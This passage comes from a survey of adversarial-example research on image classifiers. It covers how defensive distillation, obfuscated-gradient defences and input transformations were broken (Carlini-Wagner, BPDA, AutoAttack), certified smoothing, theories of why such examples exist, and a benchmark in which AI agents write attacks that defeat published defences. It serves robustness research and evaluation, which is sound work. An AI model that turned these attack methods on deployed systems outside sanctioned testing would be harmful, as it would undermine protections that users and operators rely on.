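2. Use it at the same temperature to label the training pictures with probabilities instead of single answers. A sloppy 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, again at T = 100.
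4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

The developers hoped that these richer labels would help the network generalise beyond its training pictures, including to altered ones. In their first results on MNIST, the success rate of the attack they used fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

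The protection came from the fourth step, resetting the temperature to 1. Suppose there are two classes and the second network has learned to give the right one a probability of 99.3% at T = 100. The logits must then differ by 5 after being divided by 100, so they differ by 500 before. At T = 1, the wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never moves. But dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. The network gives the same answer to every picture at T = 1 as at T = 100, so resetting the temperature can't have made it harder to fool.

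Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. They then modified the attack that the defence had stopped by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and making two other small changes. Its success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it altered about 36 pixels per digit. The modified attack fooled an ordinary network 86% of the time, though Carlini and Wagner note that they had tuned it for distilled ones.

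### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a stronger attack that doesn't need to know the temperature. It is a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change that works, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, but with a different loss. The L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ )

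Here t is the target class and the z's are the logits for x′. The function f measures how far the target class is behind the strongest other class. If the logits are 7 for the target and 12 for its closest rival, f is 5. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target must be before f stops falling. With κ = 0, the target only has to draw level, while with κ = 5 it has to lead by 5.

Because f is a difference between logits, it doesn't round to zero as a probability does. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, the slope of f becomes 100 times larger too, and the attack compensates with a smaller c, which it finds by bisection.

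To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker writes the altered picture as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searches over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid picture, and the attacker never has to cut values back after a step.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible losses on an ordinary MNIST network. Three of the five that used probabilities failed around half the time when the target class was random. The two that used logits always succeeded.

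The earlier attacks that Carlini and Wagner tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks failed on every picture, while their new attack succeeded on 100% of pictures, as did its versions for the L∞ norm and for the number of pixels changed. Distillation made the necessary changes somewhat larger. With a random target, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say distillation adds almost no value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Still, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each colour value by less than three steps out of 255.

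They also found that an attacker didn't need the distilled network's weights, because examples made with a large κ on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one.

Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM succeed against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A developer who had tested only with FGSM, even with this correction, would have concluded that the defence worked.

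### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many later defences also masked their gradients. A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to do this, but the developers of these defences had built the masking into the design, often without meaning to. Athalye and colleagues call the effect obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds, with a way for an attacker to get around each.

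**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the defence has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Both 0.52 and 0.53 become 0.5, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real defence to get the output, but compute the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. After enough small steps the value passes 0.55, the defence rounds it to 0.6, and the output changes. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works for any step that has a smooth approximation.

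**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness, such as resizing each picture by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws at each step. The same technique helps adversarial examples keep working when the camera angle changes.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a long loop, such as one that repeatedly adjusts a picture to look more natural. The loop acts like an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit as it passes through. The attacker can avoid needing the loop's gradient by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

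Five signs suggest that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks of many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't give the attacker more successes.

Each of these should be impossible if the attack is working properly.

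The checklist can reveal gradient obfuscation but can't rule it out. Athalye and colleagues warned that it may not cover every case, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat it as sufficient. The paper argues that defences based on random noise can pass the checklist while still hiding their gradients.

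### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and kept to each paper's own threat model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. These are some of the results:

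| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| JPEG compression and other transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With adversarial training added, the network was 80% accurate under their white-box attack but only 67% accurate on examples transferred from another network, which was a warning sign. The 30% in the table is also lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues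 measured for PGD training alone. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack that the developers trained it against.

The paper that proposed random resizing as a defence dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging gradients over such choices. Their attack produced the chosen wrong class for every picture, even when they counted a success only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

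PixelDefend uses an image generator to move each picture towards more likely ones before classifying it. Defense-GAN cleans pictures with a GAN, and an adapted attack partially succeeded against it, fooling it 45% of the time.

The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method. The other was much weaker, with 15% accuracy at about half the perturbation budget, but its developers had tested it properly and had never reported much higher accuracy.

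Researchers keep returning to defences that transform the image. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several of these for AI agents that view web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker adapted to it using BPDA. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% under the same two conditions. The samples were small, but the drops are well outside the margins of error.

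### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attacker designs the attack for the particular defence. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must do this after the developer has fixed every detail. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and testing has to start again. They also reject limits on computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

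By 2020 most developers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. They found that the developers' adaptive tests had usually been incomplete. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each needs careful adjustment to the defence.

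Developers of a defence have little reason to look hard for an attack that would refute their own paper. Their task is also logically harder than the attacker's, because they have to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

A fixed test can't show that a defence is robust. Multiplying an ordinary network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its answers, so the network is as easy to fool as before, but PGD with the usual loss now finds a gradient of zero for most pictures. A developer would need a less obvious trick to pass a test made of several attacks, but could find one by accident. Someone who tries fifty variations of a defence and publishes the one with the best score has partly selected for weaknesses the test misses.

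### AutoAttack

Fixed tests are still useful, because many of the broken defences would have failed a competent one. Before 2020, developers chose their own number of steps, step size and loss, and a poor choice made a defence look strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. Its settings are the same for every dataset, model and norm. It combines four attacks:

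1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, taking shorter steps when progress stalls.
2. **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR)** is the same search with a different loss.
3. **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes, instead of the worst change within a budget.
4. **Square Attack** changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding them doesn't stop it.

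The second attack deals with the problem that defensive distillation had exposed. For a picture of class y, its loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so the gradient doesn't vanish. The loss becomes positive once the network gives a wrong answer.

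The usual version now runs the second and third attacks in targeted form, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Targeting one wrong class at a time can find an error that just trying to raise the loss would miss.

The 2020 paper tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. All but one showed lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. Some of AutoAttack's four attacks fail badly on certain models, but in these tests at least one worked well on every model.

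AutoAttack set a minimum standard and made results comparable. It isn't tailored to any particular defence, so a defence that scores well against it still needs testing with an adaptive attack. The score is more informative for plain PGD-trained networks, which have no extra components to get around, than for defences that clean or randomise the input.

### Testing at every budget

AutoAttack also measures accuracy at only one budget, and a different budget can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the smallest changes that make model A misclassify five test pictures have sizes 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and those for model B have sizes 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. With a budget of 0.5, A is 80% accurate and B is 60% accurate. With a budget of 1, A drops to 0% and B stays at 60%.

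In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how defences' AutoAttack rankings change with the perturbation budget. Among CIFAR-10 models in the L2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet models in the L∞ norm moved by at least two.

Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks, such as the Carlini and Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that fools the model. One run per picture gives the whole curve, because if the smallest change an attack finds is 0.7, that attack fails on the picture at every smaller budget and succeeds at every larger one. They run a large pool of these attacks, take the smallest change that any of them finds for each picture, and call the resulting curve the attack frontier.

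Running the full pool takes a lot of computation, so they choose a smaller set of attacks in advance. The procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds either a new attack or more computing time for one already in the set, whichever gains the most per query. A query is a single forward or backward pass through the network.

They tested the chosen sets on 13 defences that they had not used to make the choice. In the L2 norm, a set limited to 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. In the L∞ norm, which most researchers use, the new sets did at least as well on ten, so AutoAttack is still stronger on some models.

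The frontier is also limited by the attacks in the pool. If they all fail against a defence for the same reason, the method reports a high frontier and no gap. It improves on AutoAttack as a fixed test, but neither can show that a defence needs to be tested with an attack nobody has written yet.

### Language models that break defences

The 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks is now open to question, because AI agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents do this. The researchers searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years, and found 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after several hours of work on each defence, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 online-course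 defences that teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

The agent gets the code, 1,000 pictures and a standard L∞ budget, and has to return altered pictures. It succeeds if it brings the model's accuracy below half of its clean accuracy. The researchers split the work into four steps. In March 2025 the best agent on real defences, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51:

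| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on a picture | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that it has a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it began attacking. Models often called functions that old software libraries didn't have, and none of them broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow. These failures don't show how robust the defences are, so the later ones are more relevant. When a defence had obfuscated gradients and the agent's steps made no progress, the model never found the right fix. Carlini and colleagues report that giving the model a published attack on the defence in its context didn't significantly help either.

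The latest published scores are from the conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*:

| Agent | Course exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Results on exercises are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on real code. A successful attack also doesn't always settle whether a method works, since the researchers sometimes ran a simplified version of it or chose poor settings.

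All of these models are several generations old, and their scores probably understate what current agents can do. In the related area of attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, and calls this a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.

### Proving robustness with random noise

Another way to end the cycle is to prove that no attack within a stated budget can succeed. Such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, so Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their study.

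Exact proofs are too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), avoids this problem by changing the classifier. The defender takes any classifier f, makes many copies of the picture x, and adds fresh random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f gives most often across the copies.

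Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of all noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If the attacker moves x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. So the share of "cat" answers can't fall too fast, whatever f is. The derivation finds the lowest share it could possibly reach:

1. The two clouds differ only along the direction of δ. Let u be the position of a noisy copy along that direction, measured from x. Before the attack, u has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Afterwards it has mean ‖δ‖₂ and the same standard deviation.
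2. The worst f for the defender answers "cat" in the places that lose the most probability when the cloud moves. The new density divided by the old is exp(u‖δ‖₂/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/2σ²), which increases with u. The worst f therefore answers "cat" wherever u is below some cutoff t, and something else everywhere above it. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other f is worse.)
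3. This f must still answer "cat" for a share p of the copies of x. If Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, then Φ(t/σ) = p, so t = σΦ⁻¹(p).
4. After the attack, the share of "cat" answers is Φ((t − ‖δ‖₂)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
5. This stays above one half as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is greater than ‖δ‖₂/σ.

The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its answer for every change smaller than the radius

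R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A change of size 0.4 could lower the share of "cat" answers to Φ(1.28 − 0.4/0.5), or about 68%, at worst. With p = 0.99, the radius would be 1.16.

The defender has to estimate p from a sample. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accepts a 0.1% chance of overestimating p. If 9,000 of the copies come out as "cat", the defender can safely assume only that p is at least 0.89, which reduces the radius to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower bound on p is 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ.

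A larger σ raises this ceiling but makes the copies harder to recognise, so p and clean accuracy both fall. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* tries to avoid this trade-off by setting a separate noise level for each picture.

### Certified accuracy in 2019 and 2025

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound. The lower bound has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error.

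In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reaches 79% at a radius of zero, 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5.

Recent systems gain much of this by using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. The proof applies to any f, so it still holds when f is the denoiser and classifier combined. Adversarial training can help too. In the 2025 paper's comparison on MNIST, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 is 69.0% for plain smoothing and 79.6% for SmoothAdv, which trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples.

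Certification takes a lot of computation. In the ImageNet experiments of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the denoiser has 552 million weights and the classifier 305 million, and each picture goes through both 10,000 times. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines proof, practical robustness and the ability to scale to the systems companies deploy.

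### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee covers only L2 changes smaller than the radius, and these radii are small. Changing every number in a 224 by 224 colour picture by one brightness step out of 255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.52, just outside a radius of 1.5. The usual ImageNet test for adversarially trained models allows changes of four steps. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1.73, which is also outside that radius. The guarantee gives no useful protection against stickers, rotated pictures or changes in lighting.

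A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Researchers testing a smoothed classifier know the right labels and count only correct answers, but in use the right labels are unknown, and the classifier can give a wrong answer with a large radius. The Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites as an adaptive attack on certified defences, exploits this. It makes smooth changes, like shading or a tint, that are large in norm but look natural. The altered picture is far outside the original's radius, so the theorem still holds, but the classifier gives the picture the wrong label and a valid certificate that nearby pictures would get the same label.

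## An experiment on why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the near-linearity of deep networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right answer. In this account, networks learn to use these patterns, and an attacker alters them.

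### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the feature tends to match the label.
- It is *robustly useful* if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each picture and f(x + δ) replaces f(x).
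- It is *useful but non-robust* if the first average is above zero and the second is below it.

The made-up dataset of Tsipras and colleagues has both kinds. Its strong feature matches the label in 95% of cases, so its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 lowers this average only to 0.84. The mean of the 10,000 weak features, once rescaled, has an average of about 0.95, so it is slightly more useful than the strong feature, but the same attack lowers its average to about −0.95.

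Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, whereas adversarial training penalises it for relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real pictures contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on data that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
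2. Pick a wrong class t for each training picture. In one version t is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat becomes "deer" and every deer becomes "dog".
3. Use a white-box, targeted PGD attack, with 100 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the picture as t.
4. Save the altered picture with the label t. To a person, it still looks like a cat, but its label is "deer".
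5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, using ordinary training.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated this on a part of ImageNet sorted into nine groups of animals, with a budget of 3. These are the accuracies on unaltered test pictures:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
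| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. (The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because more than half of the ImageNet classes in the nine groups are breeds of dog.)

The shifted labels are the stricter test. Every training picture labelled "deer" showed a cat, with a faint pattern that the first network associated with deer. If the new network had learned only from what people see, it would call cats "deer" and get almost every test picture wrong. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. The faint patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary pictures of deer, where they help to identify the class.

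As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the altered pictures with an adversarially trained network instead. Perturbations within the budget of 0.5 rarely change such a network's answer, so they should contain little that predicts t. With shifted labels, the new network's accuracy on correctly labelled pictures fell to 5.8%, and it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time. With random labels, its accuracy was 25.2%. The result therefore depends on perturbations based on what an ordinary network has learned.

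### Removing the faint patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without non-robust features. For each picture x, they took an unrelated training picture and adjusted it until the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for it as for x. They then gave the adjusted picture x's label. Features that the network ignores come mostly from the unrelated picture, so they can't predict the label.

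A network trained ordinarily on this data reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 95.25% and 4.49%. Adversarial training reached 82.48% robust accuracy at the same budget, so the filtering was incomplete. But the training data does affect how vulnerable a network is, even when the network design and training method stay the same.

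The idea could also explain transfer. Two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same faint patterns, so altering those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with shifted labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Why a classifier relies on a fragile feature

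Ilyas and colleagues show how this reliance arises in a small mathematical model with two classes, whose inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same variances. The best ordinary classifier weights each input coordinate by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose the first input has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. The weights are 1 and 40. A typical input (1, 0.1) scores 1 + 4 = 5, but lowering the second number by 0.2 takes the score to −3. The second input varies so little within each class that a tiny difference is strong evidence, but an attacker can easily fake it.

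In this model, adversarial training learns the same means but acts as if each variance σ² were larger:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

Here λ shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. The typical input now scores 0.92, and the same attack lowers it only to 0.75. The classifier no longer uses most of the evidence from the second input, which is why robustness lowers accuracy in this model.

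### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the work. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the mislabelling experiment. No attempt to replicate the results failed, and the objections were about how to interpret them.

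Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation also changes robust features slightly. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. If labels are assigned at random, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats at 1.1 and half are dogs at −0.9, so the feature averages 0.1. For pictures labelled "dog", it averages −0.1. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs from this small difference without using any non-robust feature.

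Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with the random labels, so leakage explains part of the accuracy in that version, and a deep network might exploit more of the leakage. With shifted labels the classifier reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In the example above, the pictures labelled "cat" would then all be dogs at −0.9, which teaches the wrong rule. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy with shifted labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the original researchers, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the shifted-label version partly to rule out leakage.

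**Some adversarial examples carry no useful pattern.** Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples for a network f that ten other networks f₁, …, f₁₀ still classify correctly:

minimise loss(f, x + δ, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, y), with δ inside the budget

The second term removes any pattern that would also push the other networks toward predicting t. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled f 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples transferred to a newly trained network. The figures for ordinary PGD were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the new examples correctly classified 2.5% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

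Nakkiran also built a dataset that arguably has no non-robust features. It consists of almost uniformly black or white squares, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can still tell black from white after changes of up to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a deep network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test square. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so overfitting caused the vulnerability here.

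Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing faults such as overfitting won't remove the ones that do. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between models and that models learn nothing from them, which supports the link between transfer and shared features. Their reply seems right, although the original paper's title suggests that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

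**A network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered pictures.** In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is therefore a form of distillation.

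Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network learns useful features from the first. If the first network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because the picture is green, the second learns to associate green with frogs, which is often right. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples were labeled with a network's own answers, yet training on them taught almost nothing about the true classes. Distillation alone therefore can't explain why PGD examples work.

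**The definition may be too loose.** Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has features that meet it. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) describes how to make such a feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but note that an attack would reverse only the useless part, so training on the altered pictures wouldn't have worked if the non-robust features were all of this kind. The training did work, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the definition suggests.

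### Testing the linear explanation

Ilyas and colleagues consider linearity an incomplete explanation, since making classifiers less linear hasn't made them more robust. Thermometer encoding, which deliberately broke up the near-linear behaviour, failed completely without adversarial training.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption more directly. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, such as max(0, 2x − 1), which is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a method that finds every point where a network's output bends along a line between two pictures. They applied it to the line from a picture to its FGSM copy and to a line of the same length in a random direction. If the network were exactly linear around the picture, neither line would contain a bend.

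Both lines crossed many pieces, and the FGSM line usually crossed more. For ordinary networks on one of the two datasets, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as the random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur's poster gives the example of a bird picture that FGSM altered so that the network labeled it "cat". It had 212.60 pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction and 129.46 in a random direction.

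Many pieces with nearly the same slope would still behave almost like a straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients further along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur say that this result falsifies the explanation's core assumption. It shows that the gradient changes quickly and rules out exact linearity, but Goodfellow and colleagues hadn't claimed exact linearity. An attacker needs only the effects of the pixel changes to add up in the right direction, which can happen even if the gradient changes a great deal in other directions. FGSM did change the answer for the pictures in this test.

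They also found that adversarially trained networks have up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same distance. This counts against the simple view that networks are fragile because they are too linear. It fits the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues better, because an attacker's effect on a linear model's score depends on the size of the weights, and a linear function with small weights is nearly flat.

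### How many dimensions does a class have?

Geometric explanations start from the shape of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image lies close to the set for every class.

They consider the set of inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% probability. To sample from this set, they start with random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and stop when the probability passes 90%. They then estimate the set's number of dimensions in two ways.

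The *participation ratio* measures how evenly the samples spread out. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the perpendicular directions in which the samples vary independently, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 when ten directions have equal variance. If one of them has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to 18²/90 = 3.6.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the first for about 15% of points in 20 dimensions, but for practically none in 500 dimensions. With a limited number of samples, this method underestimates the dimension when it is high, so it gives a lower bound.

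A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the participation ratio of a class was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real pictures of that class. The second method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's classes had more than 130,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions. CLIP gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters.

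Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to connect dimension with distance. They replace the class with a randomly placed ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and find that the average squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, where two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072.

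The model gets the trend right but the scale wrong. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, but an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most about 1.7.

They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far below that of an ordinary network but about 25 times that of real pictures. The search from random noise also had to travel further to reach a class with fewer dimensions. Robust ImageNet models showed the same pattern.

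The correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks because of how the researchers collected the samples. They started from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, the samples are still mostly noise, so their dimension stays high. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search had to move, which is close to what robustness measures. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test pictures they classify correctly. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional classes and see whether they become more robust.

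Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why a robust network's whole set shrinks. But a network that ignores faint patterns has fewer ways to become confident, so one would expect its set to shrink. The two explanations may describe the same change at different levels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another competing explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and the features interfere with one another.

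### Do robust networks classify pictures as people do?

If adversarial training only removed patterns that people can't see, one might expect robust networks to classify pictures much as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed. They found that even robust networks not used to make the pictures agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

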